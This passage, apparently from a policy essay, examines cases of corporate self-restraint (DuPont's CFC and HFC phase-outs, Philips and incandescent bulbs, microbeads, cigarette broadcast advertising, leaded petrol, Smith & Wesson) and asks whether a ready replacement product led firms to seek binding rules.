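In October 1991 DuPont moved its CFC deadline up to 1996, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (1991). In 1992 governments moved the treaty deadline for most CFCs to 1996 as well. DuPont then planned to stop production in 1994, but some customers weren't ready. American carmakers pointed out that 140 million cars had air conditioners that would need CFCs for servicing, and the US government asked DuPont to continue for an extra year.

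### Did the treaty produce the replacements?

Some writers on the treaty say that substitutes were readily available before the negotiations, or that the industry supported limits because it had already made a breakthrough. Dugoua tests these claims by counting American patents and scientific articles that mention any of 14 leading CFC substitutes. If the work on substitutes was largely complete before the treaty, research on them probably would not have surged afterwards.

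Research might have grown in the late 1980s for reasons unrelated to ozone, so Dugoua needed a comparison group. She chose 28 industrial chemicals from an official list of hazardous air pollutants. They have uses similar to those of the CFC substitutes but no link to the ozone layer, and mentions of them had followed a similar trend before 1987. She then measured how much more the number of mentions rose for the CFC substitutes than for the comparison chemicals, a method economists call difference-in-differences.

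From 1988 to 1992, after the treaty, there were about 21 more patents a year for each substitute than the earlier average of 5.4, an increase of almost 400%. From 1988 to 1995, there were about 13 more scientific articles a year on each substitute than the earlier average of 2.2, an increase of more than 500%.

Dugoua's second method treats all 14 substitutes as one and compares them with a blend of other chemicals weighted to match their history before the treaty. It gives smaller increases, about 135% for patents and 177% for articles. These figures are probably more reliable, because about 40% of the patents mention more than one of the substitutes and the first method counts those patents more than once.

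Companies might still have finished the work earlier and kept it secret. If so, Dugoua argues, they should have rushed to file patents before their competitors once the treaty made the chemicals valuable. Instead, the monthly figures rose gradually, with no sudden peak. Patents mentioning HFC-134a, the compound DuPont was counting on, rose from about one a year before 1987 to about 30 a year from 1987 to 1990. There is some evidence that DuPont and its American rival Allied had a head start, since within weeks of the treaty they applied for patents that later inventors cited heavily. But most of their patents came from 1989 onwards.

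The study is strong evidence against the claim that a finished replacement already existed. It is weaker evidence about how much the 1987 treaty achieved by itself, because Dugoua's estimates include the effects of ratification, national laws and the stricter targets of 1990 and 1992. The Ozone Trends Panel's report and DuPont's announcement also fall in the period, and the rise in patents becomes statistically significant only in 1989, after both. Dugoua also checked whether public alarm could explain the increase, and found that patents rose sharply even for substitutes with purely industrial uses, which consumers would never see. Pressure from shoppers was therefore probably not the main cause.

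Dugoua concludes that a modest but enforceable treaty made companies develop replacements, which then made stricter targets affordable. But the 1987 target reflected what industry thought it could manage, and companies could make many of the early cuts by recycling CFCs or wasting less of them.

### Why did DuPont change its mind?

Maxwell and Briscoe's main explanation is profit. CFC-11 and CFC-12 had earned little since the late 1970s, and DuPont had to give its large customers heavy discounts. The replacements would be specialty chemicals, which are difficult to make and are sold in smaller volumes at higher prices. Few companies could make them, and the big producers each planned to concentrate on different compounds, which would limit competition further. DuPont expected to sell less but earn more. If demand fell by two-thirds and the remaining customers paid five times the old price,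 revenue would still rise by two-thirds.

The critical case study *Du Pont* quotes Glas making much the same point. With $3 billion of CFCs sold worldwide and 70% of that about to become illegal, he saw "a tremendous market potential", though it depended on a law. The substitutes had looked unprofitable in 1981, so profit alone can't explain the change in 1986 without something that made regulation likely.

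Fear of American law better explains the timing, and DuPont had this motive whether or not it had a replacement. The British discovery of the ozone hole in 1985 had revived the issue, and EPA officials were saying that only an immediate 85% cut in production would stop chlorine from accumulating. Steed and the head of the Alliance believed that strict domestic regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted. The aerosol ban had already subjected DuPont to a limit that its European competitors escaped, so it made its support for the treaty conditional on assurances that they would gain no advantage.

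DuPont said it gave up CFCs because of the scientific evidence. The company had promised in 1975 to act on evidence, and Heckert later said it had not hesitated once hard evidence appeared. An executive told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the 1988 decision. The dates support this account better than critics tend to acknowledge. DuPont's commercial prospects can hardly have changed much between 4 and 24 March, whereas the Ozone Trends Panel's findings were new.

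But the same findings made stricter regulation more likely, as DuPont's managers recognised, so the dates are not enough to tell the two motives apart. Falkner adds that the panel's report was not conclusive and did not require any particular response. Most industries that used CFCs read the same report and kept defending the 1987 limits. Maxwell and Briscoe think managers could decide within a week because they had already committed the company to replacements in 1986. DuPont probably acted when it did because of the science, and its preparations made it willing to act alone.

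Patent expiry is the least convincing explanation. Andersen and colleagues attribute its extreme form to people who denied the ozone problem and claimed that chemical companies invented the scare because their patents were running out. DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents had played no part. The dates support them. General Motors patented the CFC family around 1928, and American patents then lasted 17 years, so the original patents had expired decades before 1986. Mostafa Tolba, who led the UN Environment Programme, argued more reasonably in 1990 that companies supported the treaty because CFCs no longer had patent protection and new compounds would be more profitable. His argument is a version of the profit explanation, because it concerns the low margins on an old product that anyone could make.

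The threat of domestic law best explains why DuPont wanted an international limit in 1986, and the prospect of profitable replacements explains why it could accept one that led to a complete phase-out. Without the replacements, DuPont might still have preferred a treaty to a harsher American law, but it would have had much less reason to volunteer a total phase-out in 1988.

### What went against DuPont

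DuPont did not get the market it had planned for, and electronics companies were the first customers to turn elsewhere. They used CFC-113 to clean circuit boards, and both they and the chemical industry had thought it especially hard to replace. In January 1988 the telephone company AT&T announced a water-based cleaner that worked as well, and other manufacturers stopped cleaning the boards altogether. World consumption of CFC-113 fell by more than half, from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. One environmental manager told Maxwell and Briscoe that his industry preferred "moving at our own pace" to waiting for DuPont.

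Falkner explains why some customers left and others stayed. Electronics firms were used to changing their methods quickly and had no close ties to the chemical industry. European aerosol makers had at first expected to use HCFC-22 but switched to hydrocarbons, which were cheaper and harmless to ozone. Refrigerator and air-conditioner manufacturers worked closely with the chemical companies and mostly waited for HCFCs and HFCs. But Greenpeace persuaded a nearly bankrupt East German manufacturer to build refrigerators that used hydrocarbons. By 1996 hydrocarbon refrigerators had 90% of the German household market, undercutting Hoechst's plans for HFCs. Safety rules effectively kept them out of the United States.

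DuPont had hoped to meet as much as 40% of future demand for CFCs with HCFCs. But besides the windfall tax on CFCs, Congress adopted limits on HCFCs in 1990, including an eventual ban on HCFC-22. DuPont argued that customers would keep using CFCs longer if they could not rely on the substitutes, and that even the threat of a ban would discourage investment.

DuPont did better internationally. In 1990 governments set only a voluntary deadline of 2040 for ending the use of HCFCs. Two years later they added HCFCs to the treaty, but American negotiators won permission for air conditioners in large buildings to use them until 2030. Falkner counts this as a success for DuPont and the French producer Atochem.

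Maxwell and Briscoe count the faster American timetable for ending CFCs as a setback for DuPont, but they also report that in 1991 its executives encouraged the EPA to speed up. Once a company has invested in replacements, an earlier ban on the old product brings the company customers sooner. The carmakers who still needed CFCs had more reason to object.

Falkner is more doubtful than Maxwell and Briscoe that the industry benefited overall. In his view, the treaty was a second-best outcome for the CFC producers, who had fought regulation for more than ten years, lost a profitable niche and paid heavily to switch. Neither account reports what DuPont earned from the replacements, so the evidence for the profit explanation is about what the company expected to earn.

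Later figures suggest that DuPont expected too much. Andersen and colleagues estimate that by 2017 only 15% of the applications that had once used ozone-depleting chemicals had switched to HFCs or similar compounds. The rest had changed to other technologies, cut their leaks or done without. If the applications that switched had accounted for 15% of the old sales volume, a price five times as high would have brought in only three-quarters of the old revenue, though a price ten times as high would have raised revenue by half. The share of applications is only a crude guide to sales, but it shows how much DuPont's plan depended on customers who had other choices.

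HFCs warm the climate, and governments agreed in 2016 to limit them too. By then, chemical companies had begun to replace some of them with HFOs.

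## What happened when other firms had a replacement in hand?

### From HFCs to HFOs

By 2007, sixteen years after it started selling HFCs, DuPont was asking Congress to limit them. Tonne for tonne, HFCs warm the climate hundreds to thousands of times as much as carbon dioxide. HFOs, which can replace them, warm it far less because they break down in the air within days or weeks.

In February 2006 DuPont announced that it had identified substitutes for HFC-134a in car air conditioners that had about 3% of its warming effect. European law was about to create a market for them by banning HFC-134a in new car models from 2011. McFarland (2007), in *Statement of Mack McFarland, Ph.D*, then suggested a wider limit to Congress on DuPont's behalf. One option was to cap the HFCs that companies could put on the market, weighted by warming effect. Such a cap favours a company with low-warming products.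 By DuPont's later figures, a seller could market more than 300 tonnes of DuPont's leading HFO for every tonne of HFC-134a it gave up.

DuPont was still developing the substitutes then, and McFarland did not offer to stop selling HFCs before a law required it. The HFC case is therefore better evidence about why companies ask for rules than about what happens after one voluntarily limits its own sales.

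By 2013 the United States, Canada and Mexico were proposing to add HFCs to the Montreal Protocol, and DuPont supported their proposals. McFarland's *The Montreal Protocol and Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs)* listed the replacements the company could offer. The table gives warming effects relative to carbon dioxide, which is set at 1, and its last column is calculated from the percentage cuts that DuPont gave.

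| Use | HFC in use (warming effect) | DuPont's replacement in 2013 | Its warming effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car air conditioners | HFC-134a (1,430) | HFO-1234yf | about 4 |
| Insulating foam | HFC-245fa (1,020) | HFO-1336mzz | about 10 |
| Home air conditioners | HFC-410A (2,088) | Two refrigerants still in development | about 520 to 1,040 |
| Commercial refrigeration | HFC-404A (3,922) | Two refrigerants still in development | about 240 to 1,410 |

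DuPont had replacement products for some uses of HFCs and candidates for others, as it had with CFCs in 1988. Neither the testimony nor the presentation gives the share of its revenue that came from HFCs.

Governments agreed to phase down HFCs in October 2016, in the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol. When Donald Trump became president a few months later, chemical companies lobbied him to keep the policy. Honeywell and Chemours, the company that DuPont had spun off in 2015 with its refrigerants business, led the effort. Axios' *Industry to Trump* reported that the phase-down was then the only Obama-era climate policy Trump had not targeted for repeal. According to a document published by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, the companies had an interest in the policy because American manufacturers had invested billions in the next generation of products. These manufacturers had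 been pressing for a worldwide phase-down since the mid-2000s.

Other companies wanted to keep selling HFCs. Two of them challenged limits that the EPA had set in 2015, and a federal appeals court partly struck the limits down in 2017. The EPA had relied on a law about chemicals that damage ozone, and the court held that the agency could not use that law to make companies replace HFCs, which don't damage ozone. Anyone who wanted a federal limit now needed a new statute.

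Congress passed the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act in December 2020. Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Hydrofluorocarbons and the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* reports that the act requires an 85% cut in HFC production and consumption by 2036. It also stopped states from making new rules for certain uses for at least five years. The Senate ratified the Kigali Amendment in 2022 by 69 votes to 27. Chemnick (2026), in *EPA's HFC delay tests Trump's made in America agenda*, attributes the AIM Act's unusual bipartisan support to geography, since companies all over the country make alternative coolants.

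The companies that wanted HFCs gone disagreed about what should replace them. The Intercept (2018) described a split between the makers of HFOs and the makers of "natural" refrigerants such as carbon dioxide and hydrocarbons. The table shows why the strictness of a limit mattered to both groups. Carbon dioxide can cool supermarket freezers, and DuPont's candidates for commercial refrigeration warmed the climate hundreds of times as much as carbon dioxide. A strict enough limit would have excluded those candidates along with the HFCs. Chemours itself went to court in 2023 over an EPA rule that restricted HFCs in particular types of equipment.

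The AIM Act's main requirement still stands. In June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge to how the EPA was carrying it out (Kurt, 2026, *SCOTUS Declines to Hear Refrigerant Case Seeking to Curb EPA Power*). But a month earlier the EPA had given supermarkets and cold-storage warehouses five or six years beyond the original 2026 and 2027 deadlines to stop buying equipment that uses HFCs.

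Manufacturers objected at once. Hillphoenix, which makes supermarket refrigeration that runs on carbon dioxide, had tripled its workforce at a Georgia factory to be ready for the original dates. Solstice Advanced Materials, which was part of Honeywell until 2025, had asked for shorter extensions to protect companies' investments. John Hurst, who runs the Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy, told Chemnick that the government was "rewarding the companies that did not invest". His organisation began as the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, which opposed controls on CFCs.

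*HVACR Trade Groups Challenge EPA Refrigerant Rule in Federal Court* (Slone, 2026) reports that trade groups for distributors and contractors sued to restore the old deadlines, and that one of them called the delay "economically reckless". California sued in July. *The Trump Administration Praised a Georgia Manufacturer* (McKenna, 2026) reports that one manufacturer, Alta Refrigeration, is also suing, but because it thinks the EPA did not loosen the rules enough.

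A company that invests in a replacement because it expects a rule is therefore taking a political risk. It has to spend the money years before the deadline, and a later government can move the deadline. T, the number of years of benefit in the earlier formula for whether going first pays, can shrink after the firm has spent the money.

### Incandescent light bulbs

On 7 December 2006 Philips, the world's largest lighting company, called for an end to the incandescent bulb. It asked industry, governments and campaign groups to act together, and thought Europe could complete the switch in about ten years.

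By one account, the company gave up its main product with nothing to replace it. The Cambridge Institute for Sustainability Leadership's *From lighting to LEDs*, a case study that quotes the company throughout, reports that incandescent bulbs made up two-thirds of its sales volume and that LEDs, which now dominate the market, were not yet commercially ready.

Both facts are less striking than they seem. Sales volume measures the number of bulbs sold rather than revenue, and incandescent bulbs were very cheap. Suppose a shop sells two ordinary bulbs at 50 cents each for every efficient bulb at $3. Ordinary bulbs are two-thirds of its volume but only a quarter of its revenue. Philips had lighting sales of €5.47 billion in 2006, mostly from products other than household bulbs. The head of its lighting division told the Associated Press that a wide switch would not change earnings dramatically,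 because consumer lighting was too small a part of them (IOL, *Lighting industry at tipping point*). Its German competitor Osram depended even less on the old bulbs. By 2008, more than 95% of its sales came from other types of lamp (LEDinside, *OSRAM welcomes the European Union directive to phase out incandescent lamps*, 2008).

Philips also had a replacement other than LEDs: compact fluorescent lamps, which had been on sale for decades and used about a quarter of the electricity of an incandescent bulb. Reason's *Bright Idea* reports that Philips sold 65 million of them in 2001 and was expected to sell 325 million in 2008. *The Global Switch to Energy Efficient Lighting* (Denneman, 2008), a Philips presentation, reported that two years after the company's call, compact fluorescents had improved a great deal, energy-saving halogen bulbs had just gone on sale, and LEDs were suitable only for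 decorative lighting. Philips therefore had a ready replacement by the definition used here, although LEDs eventually won the market.

Customers did not much like compact fluorescents, which cost more to buy, though they saved money over time, and gave a light that many people disliked. Like DuPont's new refrigerants, the lamps could not displace a cheap product that anyone could make. According to a New York Times Magazine article reposted by Relevant Science (2011), Philips told its environmental allies it was well placed to profit from the change.

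Philips asked for a limit on everyone but did not impose one on itself. According to the Cambridge case study, it used revenue from its old products to fund the development of new ones, which it could not have done if it had stopped selling the old ones. But the company was already shrinking that business. Provoost (2008) told investors in *Philips Lighting Strategy* that it had cut its incandescent factories from 20 in 2001 to 11 in 2008.

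In the United States, Philips joined the Natural Resources Defense Council and other groups in March 2007 to campaign for a phase-out of incandescent bulbs by 2016. Its main American competitor, General Electric, was developing a more efficient incandescent bulb and called a ban "absolutely unnecessary", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Big lighting firm leads move to phase out incandescent bulb*. The coalition's plan was to set an efficiency standard without naming a technology, and General Electric said it too supported better standards for all lighting.

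Congress passed such a standard that December. The Congressional Research Service's *Lighting Industry Trends* (2014) explains that bulbs had to become about 25% to 30% more efficient in stages between 2012 and 2014. A replacement for a traditional 100-watt bulb, for example, could use no more than 72 watts. Halogen bulbs met the standard at a competitive price, so companies could comply without persuading anyone to buy a fluorescent lamp. Philips spent more than $270,000 lobbying for the bill, according to Reason.

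In June 2007 the trade federation of Europe's light bulb manufacturers, which included Philips, Osram and General Electric, asked the EU for binding efficiency requirements from 2009. *The incandescent light bulb phase-out* (2021), a study of about 230 EU and Dutch policy documents, shows that the disagreement was mainly about how fast to phase out the bulbs. The manufacturers proposed five stages over nine years, while a technical study for the European Commission proposed three stages over five. The EU adopted its regulation in March 2009. The first stage took effect that September, and ordinary incandescent household bulbs were off the market by 2012.

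Denneman's presentation explains why a company that wanted the rule might still want it phased in slowly. Because efficient lamps last for years, if the EU banned all the old bulbs at once, households would buy a huge number of replacements and then hardly any. Philips forecast that demand would fall by about 60% after the peak. Manufacturers would have to build factories for the surge and then leave them idle. Philips also warned of empty shelves and of consumers hoarding the old bulbs. It argued that Europe would save about as much energy in the end under the industry's gradual plan.

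The American rule soon met resistance, much as the HFC rules did later. From December 2011 Congress barred the Department of Energy from spending money to enforce it. The major lighting companies promised to comply anyway and opposed repeal, pointing to the billions they had invested. General Electric had called a ban unnecessary in 2007, but it closed its incandescent plant in Winchester, Virginia, in 2010. Companies that have paid to comply with a rule can become its supporters, because they do not want competitors to be excused.

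### Plastic microbeads

Cosmetics companies restrained themselves before the law required it. On 27 December 2012, Unilever said it would stop using tiny plastic scrub beads in its personal care products by 2015. The beads were washing down drains and through sewage treatment plants into rivers and seas. European environmental activists had been pressing the company to act, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists (2013).

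Unilever could replace the ingredient it was giving up and keep selling the same brands of face wash, so it risked only the revenue it would lose if customers liked the new scrub less. The University of Illinois News Bureau lists the natural options as ground apricot, walnut and pecan shells, oatmeal and cocoa beans. But Unilever still needed a finished product, and it had allowed itself three years. Hurson (2015), in *Testimony of John Hurson*, told Congress on behalf of the industry's trade association that testing and reformulating a product can take many years.

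Mintz's *Legislative Action to Remove Microbeads from Personal Care Products Intensifies* (2015) describes Unilever's announcement as prompting other companies to follow. Boots and Marks & Spencer promised to stop using microbeads by the end of 2015, while L'Oréal, Johnson & Johnson and Reckitt Benckiser set a target of 2017.

Illinois passed the first state ban in 2014, and the vote was unanimous in both houses. The trade association, the Personal Care Products Council, helped negotiate the bill and supported it. The law required manufacture to end by the last day of 2017, by which time the largest companies had already promised to stop. An environmental group complained that the timetable was too lax.

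More than two dozen states considered bills, and by July 2015 eight had passed laws. *Microbeads* (Copeland, 2015) describes how the laws differed in their deadlines, the products they covered and whether they allowed biodegradable plastic. A company that sells the same toothpaste nationwide would have had to follow the strictest law or make several versions. The trade association asked Congress for a single national standard, and so did some environmental groups, which also worried about a confusing patchwork of state laws.

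Congress passed the bill in December 2015, without objection in the Senate. The *Microbead-Free Waters Act of 2015* (U.S. Congress, 2015) bans the manufacture of rinse-off cosmetics containing microbeads from July 2017 and their distribution across state lines from July 2018. Products that are also non-prescription drugs, such as some toothpastes, got an extra year. The act overrides any state microbead law that is not identical. According to HBW Insight's *Federal Microbeads Law On The Books*, a House committee had added the override and a schedule that the industry thought it could meet.

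The law closely matches what the companies had already given up. Unilever had promised to stop using beads as a scrub, and the law covers only beads "intended to be used to exfoliate or cleanse". It leaves out cosmetics that people don't rinse off, such as lip gloss and deodorant, although Copeland mentions that these could also contain microbeads. For companies that had kept their promises, the federal law cost almost nothing and removed the threat of differing state laws. It also bound any competitor that had not made a promise.

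A cheap replacement explains why hardly anyone fought the ban, but the conflicting state laws better explain why the industry wanted a federal one. Manufacturers had wanted permission to replace conventional plastic microbeads with beads made of PHA, a biodegradable plastic, which several state bills would have allowed. The federal act has no such exception, so it banned PHA beads too. This caught suppliers such as Mango Materials, which had concentrated on California's bill, off guard.

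### The replacements at 3M and StarKist

When 3M announced in May 2000 that it would stop making PFOS and related chemicals, it still had to reformulate Scotchgard, a fabric protector and its best-known product that depended on them. It later sold a version based on PFBS, a similar chemical that has four carbon atoms instead of eight and leaves the body much faster. By the definition used here, the replacement was not ready at the time of the restraint. The replacement was also incomplete, because 3M left the market for PFOS firefighting foam to competitors that used other chemicals.

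StarKist had an easier substitution to make because it needed a different supply of tuna rather than a new product. In April 1990 it promised to stop buying tuna caught by setting nets around dolphins, a method common in the eastern tropical Pacific, where yellowfin tuna often swim beneath dolphins. Boats in the western Pacific already caught large amounts of tuna without using dolphins to find it, and StarKist could sell that fish in the same cans to the same customers.

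### Talc and foam packaging

Johnson & Johnson and McDonald's both had ready replacements for something they gave up, and in neither case did a general rule follow quickly.

Johnson & Johnson had sold a cornstarch version of its baby powder for decades before it stopped selling the talc version in the United States and Canada in 2020. The company said talc baby powder made up about 0.5% of its American consumer health business. It switched to cornstarch worldwide in 2023. By then tens of thousands of people had sued, claiming that asbestos in the talc had given them cancer.

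The United States did not then ban talc in cosmetics. In 2022 Congress told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to set standard methods for detecting asbestos in cosmetics that contain talc. The FDA proposed a rule in December 2024, then withdrew it in November 2025. The rule would have required only testing, so companies could have kept selling talc that passed. In September 2024 a scientific committee of the EU's chemicals agency recommended that the EU classify talc as a presumed cause of cancer in humans. That classification normally leads to a ban in cosmetics, but the EU had not imposed one by the end of 2025.

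Johnson & Johnson had little reason to ask for a ban. It could sell cornstarch powder whether or not its rivals sold talc, so a rule would not have opened a new market for it. It also insisted that its talc was safe and did not cause cancer, and blamed falling sales partly on misinformation. It would have had trouble defending that position to a jury while campaigning for a law against talc. When a company withdraws a product but denies that it is dangerous, the withdrawal also gives regulators little evidence of danger to act on.

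McDonald's announced in November 1990 that it would replace the polystyrene foam boxes around its burgers in the United States with paper wrapping. It had been working with the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, on reducing its waste. Paper was available immediately, and the switch put almost none of the company's revenue at risk because customers were paying for the burger. But the company kept using foam cups for some drinks well into the 2010s.

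Some cities had restricted foam food packaging before McDonald's changed, including Berkeley, California, in 1988. State laws took much longer. Maine passed the first statewide ban on foam food containers in 2019, and Maryland's was the first to take effect, in 2020. The EU banned food containers made of expanded polystyrene from July 2021. More states have since passed bans, but Congress had not passed a national one by the end of 2025.

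This delay suggests that a ready replacement is not enough to produce a rule. Because paper wrapping made the change easy for McDonald's, the company gained almost nothing from imposing it on others. A rival was unlikely to win many customers by keeping foam. In the terms used earlier, R was close to N, and the stake in the rule was near zero. DuPont and Philips had more reason to lobby, because they needed a rule to sell their replacements widely.

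Foam makers had the most at stake, and they opposed bans. McDonald's had shown that a very large restaurant chain could manage without foam boxes, which should have made it easier for regulators to believe that others could too. That evidence was available from 1990, but no state acted on it for almost thirty years.

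## Has restraint become law when the firm had nothing to sell instead?

In July 1969 American cigarette makers offered to stop advertising on television and radio. They had no new product to sell, yet within nine months Congress had imposed the same limit on the whole industry. This is the clearest counterexample to the strong claim, although the companies gave up only broadcast advertising and kept selling cigarettes. Other firms without a ready replacement have had less success. They mostly held back alone when one company stopped selling a lead additive for petrol in 1925, a gunmaker accepted new limits in 2000, and three technology companies withheld facial recognition from the police in 2020.

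### Cigarette advertising on television and radio

The cigarette companies were already under pressure when they made their offer. In 1967 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, told stations that ran cigarette commercials to also give significant time to anti-smoking messages. A law restricting government control of cigarette advertising was due to expire in mid-1969, and the FCC proposed to ban the commercials altogether unless Congress objected.

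Philip Morris chairman Joseph Cullman presented the industry's offer to a Senate subcommittee on 22 July 1969, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act of 1969*. Time's *Tobacco* reported that he spoke for nine manufacturers. They would stop broadcast advertising at the end of the year if the broadcasters agreed, and otherwise by September 1970, when their contracts ran out.

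The cigarette manufacturers also asked for protection from antitrust law, as AI developers have since done. Without it, the broadcasters, who earned about $225 million a year from cigarette commercials, might have accused the manufacturers of collusion and sued for triple damages. The broadcasters had wanted to phase the commercials out over three years and opposed any exemption for the manufacturers.

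Congress instead passed a ban, which President Nixon signed in April 1970. It took effect on 2 January 1971. With a statute in place, the manufacturers no longer needed an exemption.

The tobacco companies only promised restraint and went on advertising until the ban began. A federal agency had also proposed the rule before they made the promise. The promise probably still helped the ban pass, because it removed the most determined opponents. Frank Moss, the leading critic of tobacco in the Senate, said "the dike has been broken".

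### What the cigarette makers gained

The most obvious gain was the money they no longer had to spend. Americans smoked 526.5 billion cigarettes in a year, according to Time's *The Rising Battle over Cigarette Advertising*, so $225 million is a little under a cent per pack of twenty.

Some evidence suggests that the commercials mainly moved smokers from one brand to another. *The Effect Of The 1971 Advertising Ban On Behavior* (1999), a statistical study of supply and demand, finds that cigarette advertising had no significant effect on total demand before or after 1971, though it had made the companies compete harder before the ban. A separate analysis of the industry's costs from 1963 to 2002 estimated that the companies as a group could sell their cigarettes most cheaply without broadcast advertising, which had carried about 70% of their advertising messages before the ban. But later public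 health reviews concluded that tobacco advertising does increase smoking, so the companies may also have lost some future customers.

They did not save the full $225 million either, because they moved much of the spending into print. Over the following years they also spent more on discount coupons and payments to shops.

The ban also rid the cigarette companies of anti-smoking messages, which broadcasters had to carry only because they carried cigarette commercials. Cigarette sales per person had begun to fall in 1968, and Time magazine suggested that the prospect of ending these messages had influenced the companies' decision. In 1979, the political scientist Gideon Doron pointed out that smoking had fallen faster while the messages were on the air. He called the ban one of the neater examples of an industry using regulation for its own purposes. Smoking per person rose slightly after the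 ban.

According to a timeline by the magazine Mother Jones, Cullman also saw that launching a brand without television would be too expensive for a new company. The companies won two further concessions in the same law. Congress dropped a reference to cancer and other specific diseases from the warning on cigarette packs, and it added a clause that limited what states could do. The Supreme Court ruled in 1992 that this clause blocked some claims, such as a failure to give stronger warnings in advertisements, but allowed others, such as fraud. Mother Jones therefore overstates the clause's effect when it describes it as essentially preventing states from awarding damages to smokers.

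Economists have tried to measure whether the companies profited overall. Eckard (1991), in *Competition and the Cigarette TV Advertising Ban*, compared several indicators of competition before and after the ban and found that competition had weakened. He also found a significant rise in industry profits.

In 1988 Mitchell and Mulherin had reached a similar conclusion from share prices, using a method called an event study. Suppose a cigarette company's shares normally rise and fall by the same percentage as the stock market. If the market rises by 1% on the day Congress moves towards a ban, and the company's shares rise by 3%, the extra 2% is investors' estimate of what the news is worth to the company.

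Later event studies, however, by Johnson and colleagues in 1991 and by Lamdin in *Event Studies of Regulation and New Results* (1999), found no sign that the ban had raised the returns on tobacco shares. The results depend heavily on the choice of dates, because news of a law arrives gradually through hearings, leaks and votes, and investors may have anticipated much of it. The tobacco companies were also buying businesses in soft drinks, cosmetics and pet food, so their share prices reflected more than cigarettes.

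Even a clear rise in share prices would not show that the advertising ban alone was profitable, because the same law brought the companies a milder warning and some protection from lawsuits. The evidence suggests only that the ban did the companies little harm and may well have helped them. That gave them a reason to accept it, especially when the alternative was an FCC ban without the concessions.

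The cigarette companies had been paying for the advertisements they gave up, and they went on selling the same cigarettes to the same customers. A defender of the strong claim could say that print advertisements were the replacement, but the companies had lost no product to replace. The case refutes the strong claim for costly practices that competitors would all like to abandon. It is little guide to a company that gives up the product it depends on for revenue.

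### Liggett and the settlement of 1997

Liggett, the smallest of the five major American cigarette makers, had no replacement for cigarettes when it broke with the industry in 1996 and 1997. It settled lawsuits brought by the states, admitted that nicotine is addictive, accepted limits on marketing to young people and handed over internal documents. In return, it got relief from claims that a company of its size could hardly have survived losing, and it could keep selling cigarettes. In November 1998 the larger companies reached their own settlement with 46 states, which restricted marketing across most of the industry, including outdoor advertising and cartoon characters. That settlement consisted of enforceable promises by the companies that signed it, so it is not a binding rule as defined here.

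The larger tobacco companies had first sought a federal law. In 1997 they offered to pay hundreds of billions of dollars and limit their marketing if Congress limited their liability and exempted them from parts of antitrust law. In *Competition and the Financial Impact of the Proposed Tobacco Industry Settlement* (1997), staff at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, estimated what the proposal would be worth.

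The staff calculated that the companies could win significant protection from lawsuits for as little as $15 billion in lost profits after tax. If the deal also helped them raise prices together, their extra profits would more than cover that loss, reaching between $36 billion and $123 billion over 25 years in the staff's examples. Limits on advertising would make it harder for new brands to win customers, and companies that stayed out of the deal would have to pay almost 50% more than if they had joined.

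The companies therefore had a large stake in a rule even though they had no new product to sell. But the Senate's version became much more expensive for them and offered them less protection, so they withdrew their support, and the bill died in June 1998.

### Leaded petrol

Tetraethyl lead, an additive that stops engines from "knocking", went on sale in the United States in February 1923. General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey sold it through a joint company, Ethyl. DuPont, which then owned part of General Motors, was one of the manufacturers.

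Environmental History's *Ethyl lead gas history* reports that in October 1924 men at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey "went violently insane" after making the additive. Seven of them died and 33 went to hospital. Ten more workers died at a DuPont plant and at least two in Dayton, Ohio. New York City and several other places banned leaded petrol.

Ethyl suspended sales of its lead additive for gasoline in May 1925, shortly before the US Public Health Service held a public conference on the additive. The suspension was expensive because Ethyl had been founded to sell that one product. Its owners had income from cars and oil, but Ethyl had no replacement to sell. General Motors' researchers knew that ordinary alcohol also prevented engine knock, but anyone could make alcohol, so it offered Ethyl no comparable profit.

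The companies argued at the conference that the danger was confined to refineries. Frank Howard of Standard Oil said that petrol diluted the additive by more than 1,000 to 1 and that this made it harmless to the average person. The conference asked the Surgeon General, who headed the Public Health Service, to appoint a committee of experts to judge the danger to the public.

Howell, Chesley and colleagues (1926) delivered their *Report of Committee of Seven Recognized Authorities Appointed by the Surgeon General* on 17 January 1926. After examining drivers and garage workers, they found no good reason to prohibit leaded petrol, provided that regulations controlled how companies distributed and used it. They warned that the results might be different if leaded petrol became widely used, and asked for further research.

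Officials drafted model rules for the states in *Regulations Proposed Following the Tetra-Ethyl Lead Investigation*. Ethyl resumed sales in 1926. The federal government did not begin to cut the lead in petrol until the 1970s, and its ban on leaded petrol for ordinary road vehicles took effect in 1996.

The committee's finding explains the absence of a ban more directly than Ethyl's lack of a replacement does, although the case appears to support the strong claim. Ethyl held back, no ban came, and having nothing else to sell certainly gave the company every reason to oppose one. But the experts had about eight months to look for damage that lead can take years to cause, and they put the burden of proof on those who wanted a ban. If they had found drivers falling ill, the government might have prohibited the additive whatever Ethyl wanted.

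The suspension also gave Ethyl a defence against later critics that a permanent withdrawal would not have. Because the company had stopped only until the experts reported, their report became the test of whether it could start again. When the finding was favourable, Ethyl could cite it as official support for leaded petrol.

### Smith & Wesson's agreement with the government

By early 2000 Smith & Wesson, then the largest American gunmaker, faced more than thirty lawsuits, many from cities that wanted gunmakers to pay the costs of gun violence. The federal Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) was also considering a lawsuit on behalf of more than 3,000 public housing authorities.

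On 17 March 2000 the company signed an agreement with the federal government, two states and eleven cities and counties. The U.S. Treasury's *Clinton Administration and State and Local Governments Reach Breakthrough Gun Safety Agreement* reports that the cities and counties promised to drop their lawsuits in exchange. The company hoped to gain legal relief rather than a new product.

The summary of terms in HUD's *Agreement Between Smith & Wesson and the Departments of the Treasury and Housing and Urban Development* covers both the guns and the shops that sold them:

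- Smith & Wesson would supply an external lock with every gun within 60 days and build locks into its handguns within two years.
- It would spend 2% of its gun revenue on developing "smart guns", which fire only for an authorised user, and put the technology in all new models within three years.
- Its dealers would sell at a gun show only if every seller there waited for background checks.
- A customer who bought several handguns could take one home immediately and would have to wait 14 days for the others.

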